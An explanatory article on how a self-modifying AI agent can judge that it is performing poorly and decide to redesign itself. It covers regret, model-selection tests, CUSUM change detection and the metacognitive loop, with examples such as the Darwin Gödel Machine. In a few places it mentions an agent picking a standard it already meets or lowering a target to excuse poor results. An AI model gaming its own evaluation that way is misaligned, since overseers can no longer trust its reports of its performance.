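# How an agent can tell that it is performing poorly and decide to redesign itself

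## What an agent must know to judge its own performance

A self-modifying agent chooses actions to do well by some measure and can also make lasting changes to its own code, instructions, parameters or way of learning. The idea goes back at least to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1966 about machines that might design more capable successors, and to algorithms that Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 1987. Such an agent has to judge whether its present design is good enough and, if not, whether to change it, a decision that ordinary software leaves to its programmers. The agent's own record of results lacks much of the information it needs to make that judgement.

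Most current examples combine a large language model with the software around it. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents such an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's parameters and Σ is the scaffold, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and control logic through which the model acts. Together they determine the agent's policy, the rule that maps its current situation to its next action. A redesign is a lasting change to θ or Σ. A coding agent that reads an error message and tries another command hasn't redesigned itself, because what it learned from the message normally disappears when the task ends.

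The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a system in which a coding agent rewrites its own code. The first agent has two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing whole files, and its job is to fix problems in software repositories. For each new version, a reasoning model usually reads the log of a task that the agent failed and proposes an improvement, which the agent then writes into its own code. The SWE-bench benchmark runs hidden tests on each fix and returns pass or fail. That result is the reward, and the benchmark is the evaluator because it produces the score. The design in use before a change is the incumbent, and the rewritten version is the candidate. Over 80 iterations, the best score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%.

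The agent in this process never concludes that it is performing poorly. Each iteration calls for a new version whether the current one solves 21% of tasks or 49%, and the agent cannot alter the rule that picks which version to modify next. *Organon* (2026) describes something closer to a redesign triggered by the agent's own judgement. Its agent searches for solutions to scientific and programming problems and may revise its own composition as it searches. It made its first revision after a median of four attempts and never later than the eighth, and in long searches its revisions were concentrated in plateaus, when the best result had stopped improving. On the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points placed so that the smallest triangle among them is as large as possible, the best result did not improve for 35 attempts, until the agent changed how it allotted computing time. A plateau is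 easy to detect but ambiguous, because a search also stops improving when it has come close to the best possible answer.

### The score and what was attainable

Suppose an agent's average reward is 0.60 per task. If the best available policy would average 0.62, the agent is doing well, and a redesign would probably not be worth the effort. If the best available policy would average 0.90, the agent is missing a third of the reward it could get. Its record of results can be identical in both cases.

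The standard measure of this loss is regret, the reward that the best available policy would have earned minus the reward that the agent did earn. Over T tasks,

Regret(T) = T·μ* − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)

where r₁ to r_T are the rewards on the individual tasks and μ* is the average reward per task of the best available policy. Over 1,000 tasks, the agent that averages 0.60 has a regret of 20 if 0.62 was attainable and 300 if 0.90 was.

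Earned reward depends partly on luck, so theorists often prefer a variant of regret called pseudo-regret. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses it to remove noise that the learner does not control. In *Regret Bound Balancing and Elimination for Model Selection in Bandits and RL*, Pacchiano, Dann and colleagues (2020) subtract the expected reward of the policy the agent used on each task from that of the best policy for that task, then add up the differences. This version also accounts for difficulty. An agent that meets a run of hard tasks earns less, but its pseudo-regret doesn't grow if no other policy would have done better on them.

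Regret compares the agent with the best available policy, so it depends on which policies count as available. If only those the present design can carry out are counted, an agent stuck at 0.60 may have no regret at all. A decision about redesign has to include the policies a changed design could carry out. Pacchiano and colleagues describe a common kind of learning problem in which a good learner's regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks if the best policy is within its reach, but in proportion to the number of tasks if it is not. If regret equals the square root exactly, it is 10 after 100 tasks and 100 after 10,000, so the average loss per task falls from 0.10 to 0.01. An agent held at 0.60 by its design, where 0.90 is possible, keeps losing 0.30 per task however long it practises, unless it is redesigned.

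The agent never observes its regret, because it sees the reward for what it did but not for what it could have done. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) distinguishes full feedback, where the learner sees the reward every action would have earned in each round, from bandit feedback, where it sees only the reward for the action it played. A coding agent is mostly in the bandit setting. It learns whether its fix passed the tests, but not whether it would have found the bug with a better search tool. In the formula above, the agent can get the sum of rewards from its log, but it doesn't know μ*. *Regret Balancing for Bandit and RL Model Selection* (2020) uses an estimate of the best action's value to compute an "empirical regret", which is only as accurate as that estimate. Under suitable assumptions, tests that compare several learners can also bound the regret without measuring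 it.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, explains why it is hard for an agent to reason out what would have happened if it had chosen differently. An agent that can predict its own behaviour knows that it will not take the alternative, so it has to evaluate a supposition it knows to be false. In the survey's example, an agent that decides by searching for proofs takes a five-dollar bill instead of a ten because it can prove that taking the ten would yield nothing. The proof works only because the agent doesn't take the ten. Present-day coding agents don't decide by proof and can run a candidate to see what it does, so the example is an extreme case for them. They still face a milder form of the problem, because an agent that wrongly rates an option as bad will avoid it and may never get the feedback that would correct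 the rating.

### Four questions

To judge its own design, an agent must answer four questions: what results it got, what results were attainable, what caused the difference, and whether a changed design would do better. Each question requires different knowledge, and an agent can answer one without being able to answer the others.

To judge its results, an agent needs an evaluator that measures the right thing and enough tasks. Rong He's *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) reanalyses the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which each version was scored on the benchmark only once. The paper estimates that scoring the same version again could shift the result with a standard deviation of up to about 3.3 percentage points, so two versions that score three points apart may be equally good.

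To know how well it could have done, an agent needs information from outside its own log: another agent's score on the same tasks, a known optimum, or the results of a different design.

An agent must also know why it failed. A failed fix may come from an editing tool that overwrites whole files, a model that misread the bug, faulty tests or a task that nobody could solve. Rewriting the tool helps only if the tool was at fault. The Darwin Gödel Machine experiments used a version of SWE-bench from which people had filtered out the unsolvable tasks, but a deployed agent gets no such help. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* that a candidate's overall score doesn't specify which of its mechanisms to keep.

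A rising score is weak evidence that an agent has found the cause of its poor performance. One simulation of the Darwin Gödel Machine used edits that helped or hurt by chance, with no effect on average, and applied the system's own selection rules to them. The median best score across simulated runs was 0.51, compared with 0.50 in the real run. Because the simulation took its settings from the real run's logs, it shows only that blind variation plus selection would be enough to produce such a score, not that this is what happened. But it does mean that a system with a decent evaluator can raise its score a lot without a correct diagnosis.

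To judge whether a changed design would do better, an agent has to consider all its tasks, including those it already gets right. By He's count, a typical edit in the main run repaired about 7 tasks out of 58 and broke about 6, so an agent that looked only at the repairs would overrate the edit. "Better" can also refer to the agent's own performance or to that of its descendants. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that the best current agent isn't necessarily the one that will produce the strongest descendants. Zhang and colleagues assume that the two go together, because modifying a coding agent is itself a coding task, but He found no sign in the logs that higher-scoring parents made more helpful edits.

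ELITE, a recent method that Ren and colleagues propose for coding agents, seems to do without most of this. It makes several independent modifications of the same parent, inspects the resulting code, merges the parts that look compatible and checks that the result runs. It never uses a candidate's task results. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark, its agent's score still rose from 60.0% to 85.6%, compared with 86.7% for the Darwin Gödel Machine. So an agent can improve its design without measuring its performance, at least in this setting, but it cannot tell that it has improved. The researchers learned of the improvement from tests outside the loop, and ELITE would have kept modifying its agent in the same way if the scores had fallen.

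### One failure and a poor record

Knowing that one failed a task is different from knowing that one performs poorly overall. Psychologists who study metacognition, people's judgement of their own thinking, call these local and global judgements. *The future of metacognition research* gives the example of a student whose confidence in one answer affects her estimate of how she did on the whole exam, which then affects her estimate of her academic aptitude. How people combine local judgements into a global one is less clear, according to *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence*.

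An artificial agent may be able to judge its overall performance but not its individual answers, or the reverse. Suppose an agent gives itself a 60% chance on each of 100 tasks and passes 60 of them. Its overall estimate is exactly right, but it doesn't know which 40 tasks it failed, so it can't tell which answers to redo or hand to a person. Another agent has a reliable test for every task and can list its 40 failures, but it doesn't know whether 40 is many. It has no grounds for a redesign until it learns how others do on the same tasks. Errors in the individual judgements also don't always cancel when the agent adds them up. If it overrates every answer by 15 points, as overconfident language-model agents may, its overall estimate is also 15 points too high.

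An agent can also judge its performance correctly and still fail to act on that judgement. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) separates monitoring, where a system assesses its own work, from control, where it uses that assessment to decide what to do next. The evidence for monitoring and the evidence for control are not equally strong, and a model may carry information about the quality of its answer without reliably acting on it.

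### The order of the procedure, and two ways to get it wrong

In *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement*, Anderson and Perlis proposed an early procedure for joining the two, the metacognitive loop, in which a system notices that something is wrong, assesses it, and guides a solution into place. They wanted to improve on ordinary programs, which, as *A self-help guide for autonomous systems* puts it, typically don't "even notice when things go wrong".

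An agent that rewrites itself first needs a standard of performance, because it can't tell whether it is performing poorly without one. It then gathers evidence of how it is doing, looks for the cause of any shortfall, and decides whether a redesign is worth doing. If it goes ahead, it tests the new version against the old one and undoes the change if the new version is worse. It should choose the standard before seeing its results, because otherwise it could pick one that it already meets. It also needs to save the old version before making the change, or it won't be able to undo the change.

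An agent judging its own performance can raise a false alarm when it is performing adequately or miss a failure when it is performing poorly. With limited evidence, it can reduce one error only by increasing the other. Suppose that solving 60% of tasks is adequate, solving 40% is poor, and the agent judges its performance poor if it solves 12 or fewer of 25 independent tasks. An adequate agent then raises a false alarm about 15% of the time, and a poor one misses its failure equally often. Lowering the threshold to 10 reduces false alarms to about 3% but increases missed failures to about 41%. With 100 tasks and a threshold of 50, both rates fall below 3%.

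More tasks reduce only the errors that come from chance, so they don't help an agent whose standard is wrong. A false alarm is also more likely to be discovered than a missed failure. After a false alarm, the agent builds a candidate, and a fair test against the current design will probably show no gain, so the agent loses only the effort of building and testing. An agent that misses a failure has no candidate to test. If it scores 0.60 when 0.90 is attainable, it keeps losing 0.30 per task, and its log looks the same as it would if 0.60 were the best possible score.

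## Comparing results with a standard

An agent with an average score of 0.60 needs a standard to compare it with. It could use a fixed target, the best attainable score, its own earlier results, the results of a rival design, or a guarantee that came with its design. Some of these standards require much more knowledge than others, and an agent that uses only one can miss failures that another would reveal.

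### Fixed targets and known optima

A fixed target is the easiest standard to apply, because the agent needs only the target and its own average result. The target has to come from a need or from knowledge of the environment. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) gives the example of an animal that must find food about once every two days to survive, so a feeding ground is good enough only if it yields food on at least half of the animal's visits. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2024) describes a cloud service operator who wants at least 99% of requests to meet a time limit. The operator tries different configurations but can settle for an acceptable one instead of searching for the best. Herbert Simon called this satisficing.

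Feng and colleagues propose SELECT, an algorithm that uses an ordinary learning algorithm to find a promising option and then tries that option a set number of times. SELECT keeps the option only while the lower end of the confidence interval for the option's average stays above the target, and otherwise resumes the search. When some option beats the target, the total expected shortfall stays below a constant however long the agent runs, although the constant grows as the target approaches the best attainable average. When no option beats the target, SELECT has the same regret guarantee as the learning algorithm it searches with.

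Other methods work badly when the target is out of reach. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) studies a rule that values each option by its share of past trials multiplied by its average reward minus the target. If every average is below the target, all the values are negative, and the options with the fewest trials have the values closest to zero. The agent therefore keeps returning to whatever it has tried least. In simulations with eight options and a target of 1.0, the highest possible reward, the agent never settled on an option, and its regret grew in proportion to the number of trials. A self-modifying agent with such a target could likewise keep redesigning itself, however good its current design was.

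Regret fell when the agent lowered the target in response to its results. The rule in these simulations limits how far the target can drop, which matters because lowering a standard after seeing the results is normally a way to excuse poor performance. The target never falls below the best average the agent has observed, and it stays well above that average while the other options have had few trials. The agent can therefore stop aiming for 1.0 without accepting an option that looks worse than one it has already tried. This protection covers only the eight options in the simulation, and a self-modifying agent may have better designs available that aren't on its list.

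An agent that knows the best attainable average can estimate its regret directly from its own results. *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits* (2013) shows that an agent can keep its total regret below a fixed limit forever if it knows both this optimum and a minimum margin by which the best option beats the others. With neither, regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of trials. Knowing the margin alone isn't enough to keep regret bounded. The optimum helps because an agent that averages 0.60 and knows 0.90 is attainable can tell that it should keep looking, even if it has never tried anything better.

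Few agents know the optimum, and the top of the scoring scale, which was the unreachable target in the simulations, is a poor substitute. The ideal fixed target lies between the averages of the best and second-best options, because only the best option then meets it. But an agent could hardly set this target without already knowing most of what it was trying to learn.

### Past results, rivals and guarantees

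To compare its performance with its past performance, an agent needs a record of its results and some reason to think its tasks haven't become easier or harder. This comparison can reveal a decline, but not that a design has been poor from the start. An improvement on past results, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine's, also doesn't show how much more improvement was possible.

An agent can learn something about what score was attainable by comparing its results with those of a rival design. If the rival averages 0.70 on the same kind of task, then about 0.70 or more was attainable, even if the agent doesn't know the optimum. But the rival may be poor too, so its score is only a lower limit on what was possible. Someone also has to run the rival, and every task it handles badly adds to the total loss.

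Some learning algorithms come with a mathematical guarantee that their regret after n tasks will be at most R(n) if the environment meets certain conditions. This is a more demanding standard than a rival's score, because it limits how far the algorithm can fall short of the best available policy. An agent can't observe its regret, so it can't check directly whether the guarantee has held. Pacchiano and colleagues showed in 2020 that a rival's results can sometimes prove that the guarantee has been violated.

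### Regret bound balancing and elimination

Regret bound balancing and elimination uses a selector to choose among several learners. Each learner is a complete learning algorithm with its own claimed regret bound R(n), and the selector isn't told which bounds are true. In one application, each learner uses only some of the features that describe an action, and its bound holds only if the other features don't matter. If the bound is false, the learner's design is too simple for its environment.

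For each task, the selector picks the learner with the smallest claimed regret so far, R(n), where n is the number of tasks that learner has handled. A learner's claimed regret grows only when the selector uses that learner, so this rule keeps the claims nearly equal. If the claims are true, each learner's regret is at most about their common value, and the total regret is at most about that value times the number of learners.

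After each task, the selector checks the claims with a misspecification test, named after the paper's term for a learner whose regret exceeds its claim. The test relies on two facts about μ*, the average reward of the best available policy. No learner can do better on average than the best policy except by luck, so every learner j provides a floor:

μ* ≥ average of j − allowance for luck

If learner i's claim is true, it has lost at most R(n)/n per task compared with the best policy, so it also provides a ceiling:

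μ* ≤ average of i + R(n)/n + allowance for luck

If i's ceiling is lower than j's floor, no value of μ* can be both below the ceiling and above the floor. The floor doesn't depend on any claim, so i's claim must be wrong, and the selector eliminates i. The selector can do this without the value of μ*, because no value would be consistent with i's claim.

The confidence term allows for luck and shrinks as a learner handles more tasks. Pacchiano and colleagues choose it so that, with high probability, it is large enough to account for luck for every learner after every task. The selector can therefore repeat the test any number of times without increasing the chance of eliminating a learner whose claim is true.

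### An example with two learners

Suppose learner A has a claimed bound of 2√n and learner B has one of 4√n, and let the allowance for luck be √(5/n). This is a realistic size: the constants in Pacchiano, Dann and Gentile (2024), in *Data-Driven Online Model Selection With Regret Guarantees*, give about √(4.7/n) for two learners and a 5% chance of error. Balancing the claims gives A four times as many tasks as B, so after 12,500 tasks the selector's records could look like this:

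| | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks handled | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Claimed limit on regret | 200 | 200 |
| Claimed limit on loss per task | 0.020 | 0.080 |
| Average reward | 0.600 | 0.700 |
| Allowance for luck | 0.022 | 0.045 |
| Floor for μ* | 0.578 | 0.655 |
| Ceiling for μ*, if the claim is true | 0.642 | 0.825 |

A's ceiling of 0.642 is below B's floor of 0.655, so A's claim is false and the selector eliminates A. Even with the full allowance for luck, A's regret was at least 329, well over its limit of 200. The exact value of μ* is still unknown, but it is at least 0.655, and at most 0.825 if B's claim is true.

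Now suppose that B had averaged 0.68 instead. Its floor would be about 0.635, below A's ceiling, so the selector could draw no conclusion about A's claim. It could still be confident that B had done better than A so far, because even a generous allowance for bad luck would raise A's average only to 0.622. But A's claim also permits a loss of 0.02 per task for mistakes made while learning, which is enough to make A's results compatible with the claim. If both averages stayed the same, A would fail the test after about 12,000 tasks of its own and 3,000 of B's.

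### What the test requires

The test works only if the selector has tried a rival. If it had tried only A, it would have a ceiling of 0.642 and no other result to compare it with. The balancing rule ensures that every remaining learner gets some use, because an unused learner's claim stays the same while the others grow. An agent that always uses the design it currently rates highest has no such guarantee.

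The test also depends on how well the rival performs. If B had averaged 0.60 as well, neither learner would have failed, even if 0.90 was attainable. The test can never eliminate the learner with the highest floor, because its ceiling is above its own floor and therefore above every other learner's floor. An agent therefore can't use this test to discover that all of its designs are poor.

A bad learner can also go undetected if its claim is very cautious. Rewards in this setting lie between 0 and 1, so a claimed bound of R(n) = n can't be false. The balancing rule limits the damage by giving fewer tasks to learners with larger claimed bounds. For this reason, B received a quarter as many tasks as A, even though B was the better learner.

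The learners' tasks must also be comparable. The floor and the ceiling contradict each other only if they refer to the same μ*, and if B had received easier tasks, its 0.70 might reflect the tasks rather than its design. Pacchiano and colleagues call a direct comparison "meaningless" when one learner may have seen only unfavourable situations and another only favourable ones. In such cases, their selector chooses learners at random, with probabilities that keep the claims balanced. For every task, including those that other learners handle, each learner also supplies a lower bound on the reward it would expect from its own choice. The selector can then compare floors and ceilings over all the tasks so far. A contradiction is less informative in this version, because it proves that at least one claim is false without identifying which.

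Finally, at least one learner's claim must be true for the selector to limit total regret. The selector can refute a false claim without this condition, because B's floor is evidence against A whether or not B's own claim is true. But if B's claim is also false, the selector will correctly eliminate A and then give every remaining task to B, with no limit on what B loses. When a learner's claim is true, total regret stays within that learner's claimed bound multiplied by a factor. For claims proportional to √n, the factor grows with the number of learners and the size of the true claim. If the learners with false claims lose a steady amount on every task, the selector eliminates them fairly early, and over a long run the factor falls to roughly the number of learners.

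### Estimating regret from results

Mathematical guarantees usually overstate a learner's real regret by a large factor, and many learners have no guarantee at all. The 2024 method of Pacchiano and colleagues therefore estimates a regret coefficient for each learner from the rewards it receives. This is the learner's regret so far divided by √n, where n is the number of tasks it has handled, but the coefficient cannot fall below a small minimum. The method then uses the coefficient multiplied by √n in place of the claimed bound.

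One version, D³RB, starts every learner with the same low coefficient and runs much the same test as before. When a learner fails, D³RB doubles the learner's coefficient instead of eliminating the learner. Suppose A and B from the example had reached coefficients of 2 and 4. When A failed the test, its coefficient would double to 4, its ceiling would rise to 0.662, and it would pass. But its estimated regret would now be 400, compared with 200 for B. Unless B failed the test, the selector would give B the next 7,500 tasks, until B's estimate also reached 400. A would lose most of its work but could be used again later, which matters if it learns slowly but eventually does well.

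A second version, ED²RB, calculates the coefficient directly from the gap between a learner and its best rival, after allowing for luck. For A this gives about 3.3. Both versions measure regret only against the best rival, so a loss that all the learners share doesn't appear in the estimates. If the best policy would average 0.90 and every learner averages 0.60, each keeps a low coefficient.

Pacchiano and colleagues compared the two versions with five other selection methods on six synthetic problems, repeating each experiment 100 times. Their versions had the lowest regret on five problems. On the sixth, a standard rule called UCB, which picks the learner with the highest plausible average, had a regret of 918, compared with 1,413 for ED²RB and 1,608 for D³RB. They also tested the older balancing method, giving it several copies of each learner with different claimed bounds. Its regret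 was two to fifteen times that of D³RB, partly because the copies gave it so many learners to try.

On one of the six problems, all the learners were copies of the same algorithm. D³RB still had much lower regret than a single copy working alone, because some copies got stuck on a bad option early and D³RB shifted its tasks to those that didn't. An adequate design can therefore perform poorly because of an unlucky run, in which case the agent may only need to start again. But an agent that has tried just one copy can't tell whether bad luck or a faulty design caused its poor results.

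### Selecting among reinforcement-learning agents

In *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection*, Afshar and Pacchiano (2025) applied D³RB to agents that learn by trial and error with neural networks. Their selector assigns each episode, such as one play of a game, to one of several agents, which then learns from it. In their first experiment, the agents learned four Atari video games with DQN, a standard algorithm, and differed only in network architecture. The researchers also trained each architecture separately to find the best one.

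The selector scored about as well as the best architecture, which received between 41% and 58% of the episodes, depending on the game. An even split among the three would have given it 33%. On Ms. Pac-Man, the selector barely separated the best architecture, which received 41% of the episodes, from another that received 40%. In all four games, a large share of the training went to worse architectures, because the selector had to train them to learn that they were worse. According to the paper's analysis, an agent's share of the episodes is roughly inversely proportional to the square of its regret coefficient, so an agent with half the coefficient of another would receive about four times as many episodes.

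In a second experiment, five agents learned to control simulated robots with another standard algorithm, PPO. They differed in step size, which sets how much an agent changes after each batch of experience. The researchers compared six selection methods on three tasks, and D³RB and ED²RB did best. UCB was ahead early in training but then levelled off. According to the selection records, it kept choosing a step size that worked well at the start, even after others became better. The best design can therefore change while the agents are still learning, so a selector has to keep trying designs that did worse earlier. The older balancing method did much worse than D³RB. Afshar and Pacchiano attribute this to its use of theoretical bounds instead of realised results. Both experiments used only three random seeds, so small differences between the methods may be due to chance.

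Afshar and Pacchiano also calculate how many copies of an unreliable agent a selector would need. If each training run fails independently 30% of the time, three copies give a 97% chance that at least one succeeds. However, the guaranteed limit on total regret grows with each added copy or alternative design, which the paper describes as a barrier to large-scale use. The researchers chose every architecture and step size in advance. The selector can find that one existing design is worse than another, but it can't produce a new one, so a self-modifying agent would have to build a candidate before comparing it with the current design.

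All of these selectors judge what is attainable from the learners they have tried. *Bayesian Online Model Selection* (Afshar, Zhang and Pacchiano, 2026) instead gives the selector a prior, meaning starting beliefs about which environments are likely, and updates those beliefs after every task. Before each choice, the selector draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs. It works out the best average reward in that environment, estimates how much each learner's past actions would have lost by comparison, and picks the learner with the smallest loss. Because the standard no longer comes from the best learner, the selector can find that every learner is poor. But its conclusions now depend on its prior, and the method's regret guarantee assumes that the prior is correct. In experiments where the selector had a wrong prior, it recovered better if at least one of its learners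 had a correct one.

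## Noticing a decline and telling whether the agent is at fault

An agent that runs only one design can still look for a decline by comparing its latest results with its earlier ones, but a bad stretch may be due to luck. Suppose an agent normally solves 70% of its tasks and has just failed six out of ten. Even if it is as good as ever, it will do at least this badly in about 5% of ten-task stretches, so this will happen many times over a long record.

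### The CUSUM test

Factories had the same problem with machines that might start making faulty parts. One early tool, the Shewhart chart, compares only the latest measurement or batch of measurements with a limit. The survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains that this loses the information in earlier measurements. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which carries evidence over from one result to the next and is much better at detecting small changes.

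CUSUM needs two success rates, one for normal performance and one for a decline. After each task, the agent divides the probability of the result under the declined rate by its probability under the normal rate, and takes the logarithm. With a normal rate of 0.7 and a declined rate of 0.5, this gives

success: ln(0.5/0.7) ≈ −0.34

failure: ln(0.5/0.3) ≈ +0.51

The agent adds this number, Z, to a running sum W, and resets W to zero whenever it would become negative:

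Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + Zₙ), with W₀ = 0

It raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold. Starting from zero, two failures bring W to 1.02, and a success then lowers it to 0.69. With a threshold of 7, fourteen failures in a row would raise an alarm, and so would a longer run of mixed results with too many failures.

While the agent solves 70% of its tasks, each task lowers the sum by 0.08 on average, and the reset keeps W near zero. Once the agent solves only 50%, W rises by about 0.087 per task and reaches 7 after roughly 80 tasks. Without the reset, the sum would be about −82 after 1,000 tasks at the 70% rate, and it would then take about 940 tasks at the 50% rate to return to zero.

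A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays the true ones. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, review the work of the statistician Gary Lorden, who proved that with a threshold of a, an agent that hasn't declined will on average complete at least eᵃ tasks before a false alarm. For the fall from 0.7 to 0.5:

| Threshold | Average delay after the fall | False alarms, on average at least |
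| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 57 tasks | 148 tasks apart |
| 7 | 80 tasks | about 1,100 tasks apart |
| 10 | 115 tasks | about 22,000 tasks apart |

These guarantees are cautious. With a threshold of 7, the actual average time between false alarms for these two rates is closer to 19,000 tasks. Raising the threshold is a good trade for the agent, because the detection delay grows in proportion to the threshold while the time between false alarms grows exponentially.

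Lorden also showed in 1971 that, when false alarms must be very rare, no other test can have a meaningfully shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) gives an intuitive reason. Each result after the decline supplies some evidence on average, and any test has to collect enough of it to justify an alarm. In the example, the average is 0.087 per task. A smaller decline supplies much less evidence per task, so at the same threshold a fall from 0.7 to 0.6 takes about 310 tasks to detect, and a fall to 0.65 takes about 1,200.

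A single pass or fail gives an agent little evidence about whether its performance has declined. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* uses CUSUM to find where a language model's text begins to contain fabrications, and estimates that each token (a word or part of a word) provides about 3.5 units of evidence. That is about 40 times as much as one task provides in the example, because the detector uses 33 measurements per token instead of a single verdict. An agent that also logs how long its tasks take or how often it has to retry a command might notice a decline sooner, as long as those measurements change when its performance does.

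### Choosing the two rates

The agent has to choose both rates before running the test. With rates of 0.7 and 0.5, W tends to rise only if the true success rate is below about 0.60. An agent that slips from 0.70 to 0.62 will therefore raise an alarm only by chance, while one that falls to 0.30 will raise it after about 27 tasks. A variant called GLR-CUSUM replaces the fixed declined rate with whichever rate best fits the recent results. This takes more computation because the agent usually has to go back over past results instead of updating a single number.

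An agent that overestimates its normal rate will raise more false alarms. If an agent that solves 60% of its tasks measures its normal rate during a lucky period and gets 70%, W no longer tends to fall between alarms, and the agent will raise a false alarm about every 300 tasks. Tasks that succeed or fail together also cause extra false alarms, because Lorden's guarantee assumes independent results. If a coding agent fails ten tasks in a row from one difficult repository, it has less evidence of a decline than ten independent failures would give it.

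CUSUM can't detect that a design was always poor if the agent takes its normal rate from its own record. An agent that has solved 50% of its tasks from the start would then raise an alarm only by chance. If a designer had set the normal rate at 70%, the same agent would raise an alarm after about 80 tasks. An agent that keeps updating its normal rate from recent results can also miss a slow decline, because the normal rate falls along with its performance.

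### Harder tasks or a worse agent

An alarm is evidence that the success rate has fallen, but at least four changes could cause a fall from 0.7 to 0.5. The tasks may have become harder. The environment may have changed, for example because a website the agent uses has a new layout. The evaluator may have started rejecting correct answers. Or the agent may have gotten worse, perhaps because of a bad redesign or a memory full of outdated notes.

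To separate these causes, the agent needs things that it saved before the decline: a fixed set of tasks, a working copy of an earlier version of itself, and some old answers with the evaluator's verdicts on them. It can then run its current version on the old tasks, run the old version on the new tasks, and submit the old answers to the evaluator again. If only one thing has changed, the results should look like this:

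| What changed | Current version on old tasks | Old version on new tasks | Evaluator on old answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | 0.7 | 0.5 | Same verdicts |
| Environment | 0.5 | 0.5 | Same verdicts |
| Evaluator | 0.5 | 0.5 | Different verdicts |
| Agent | 0.5 | 0.7 | Same verdicts |

In practice the pattern will be less clear. With 100 tasks per run, the difference between two scores can vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, so a fall of 20 points is unlikely to be luck. With 25 tasks the standard deviation is about 14 points, and the same fall could easily be luck. An agent with a memory may also do well on the old tasks because it remembers them, even though it has declined. The agent also has to run the old tasks in the present environment, because if it runs them in a saved copy of the old one, a change in the environment will look just like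 harder tasks.

Comparison with the earlier version can mislead too. If both versions use the same outside language model and its provider has made it worse, both will do badly on the new tasks, and the agent would attribute the decline to the environment. That may be the most useful conclusion for an agent that can rewrite its prompts and tools but not the model.

An agent that isn't at fault for a decline may still need to redesign itself. Harder tasks don't in themselves increase regret, so the agent has to find out whether another design would handle them better. It can't learn this by testing its old version, which does as badly on the new tasks as the current one.

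### The metacognitive loop

An agent using the metacognitive loop, which Anderson and Perlis set out in 2005, can respond to a problem without first finding its cause. *The metacognitive loop I* (Anderson, Oates and colleagues, 2006) defines a perturbation as any change that affects performance, "whether in the world or in the system itself". The loop's three steps are noting, assessing and guiding. The agent notes a problem when a result violates its expectations for a single action or for its general performance.

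Anderson and colleagues give the example of a robot in a road race that ran into a fence its sensors couldn't detect and kept trying to drive forward until people shut it down to save its motors. A robot that expected to make progress could have noticed that it wasn't making any, even if it knew nothing about fences, and then tried something else or called for help. They argue that a limited number of such general responses will handle most problems. Haidarian, Dinalankara and colleagues make the same claim for a later version in *The Metacognitive Loop*.

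Monitoring can also do harm, because an agent that responds to a false alarm disturbs a design that was working. By Anderson and colleagues' accounting, and leaving aside the computing cost, the loop helps if

true detections × value of each > false alarms × cost of each

They tested it on agents that learned to collect rewards on an 8-by-8 grid, with one reward in each of two opposite corners. The agents used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-term value of each move from each square. Each agent made a random move 5% of the time and otherwise made the move with the highest estimate. After 10,000 moves, the researchers abruptly changed the rewards. In the most severe cases, a reward of 10 and a penalty of −10 swapped corners. The researchers tested 22 different changes, running each one 20 times. They measured performance as the average reward per move divided by the average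 that an ideal policy would earn.

The standard agent kept learning throughout, so it could adapt without any monitoring, but larger changes made its recovery worse. When a penalty became a reward, the agent seldom found out, because it had learned to avoid that corner. When a reward became a penalty, the agent kept heading towards it for some time because of its old estimates.

After three unexpected rewards in a row, the simplest version of the loop discarded everything the agent had learned. A more sensitive version also counted an anomaly when the agent took three times as long as expected to reach a reward, or when its average reward fell to 85% of the expected level. Two other versions kept what the agent had learned but raised the share of random moves to 80%. One held it there for 2,000 moves, and the other lowered it gradually over the same period. The last version, which the researchers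 called sophisticated, graded anomalies by seriousness. It started learning from scratch only if three of them added up to a serious problem, and otherwise raised the share of random moves temporarily.

| Version | Performance after the change | Performance in the last 2,000 moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard Q-learning | 0.530 | 0.60 |
| Simple | 0.545 | not given |
| Sensitive | 0.546 | 0.64 |
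| More random moves, held steady | 0.510 | 0.70 |
| More random moves, gradually reduced | 0.526 | 0.66 |
| Sophisticated | 0.567 | not given |

The overall gains are modest but vary widely between cases. Starting again helped most after large changes. After the smallest one, in which rewards of 19 and 21 swapped places, the simple version did worse than standard Q-learning because it threw away a policy that was still nearly right. The sensitive version overreacted and in some runs went through three or four policies. Extra exploration hurt performance at first and helped only towards the end, so its value depends on how long the agent will work under the new conditions.

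The sophisticated version did best because it matched its response to the problem. It sometimes underestimated the most severe changes, because its experience came mostly from the places its old policy favoured and it had little evidence of what had changed elsewhere. After each response, it waited 2,000 moves before making another, which gave the new policy time to work.

Changes were easier to notice in these experiments than they usually are, because the rewards on the grid didn't vary by chance. A single unexpected reward meant that something had changed. An agent that normally solves 70% of its tasks would fail three in a row about once every 50 tasks even when nothing was wrong, and under the simple rule it would start again each time. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the agent could compare its results with a model of the rewards it expects, which would bring the method closer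 to CUSUM. The researchers also always changed the world and never the agent, so the assessment step had to judge how serious a change was but not where it came from.

Anderson and colleagues' agents could recover slowly without the loop because the agents never stopped learning. The researchers point out that monitoring matters more for a system that doesn't learn continuously, since its performance will stay low until something prompts a repair.

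### Three faults in the service behind Claude

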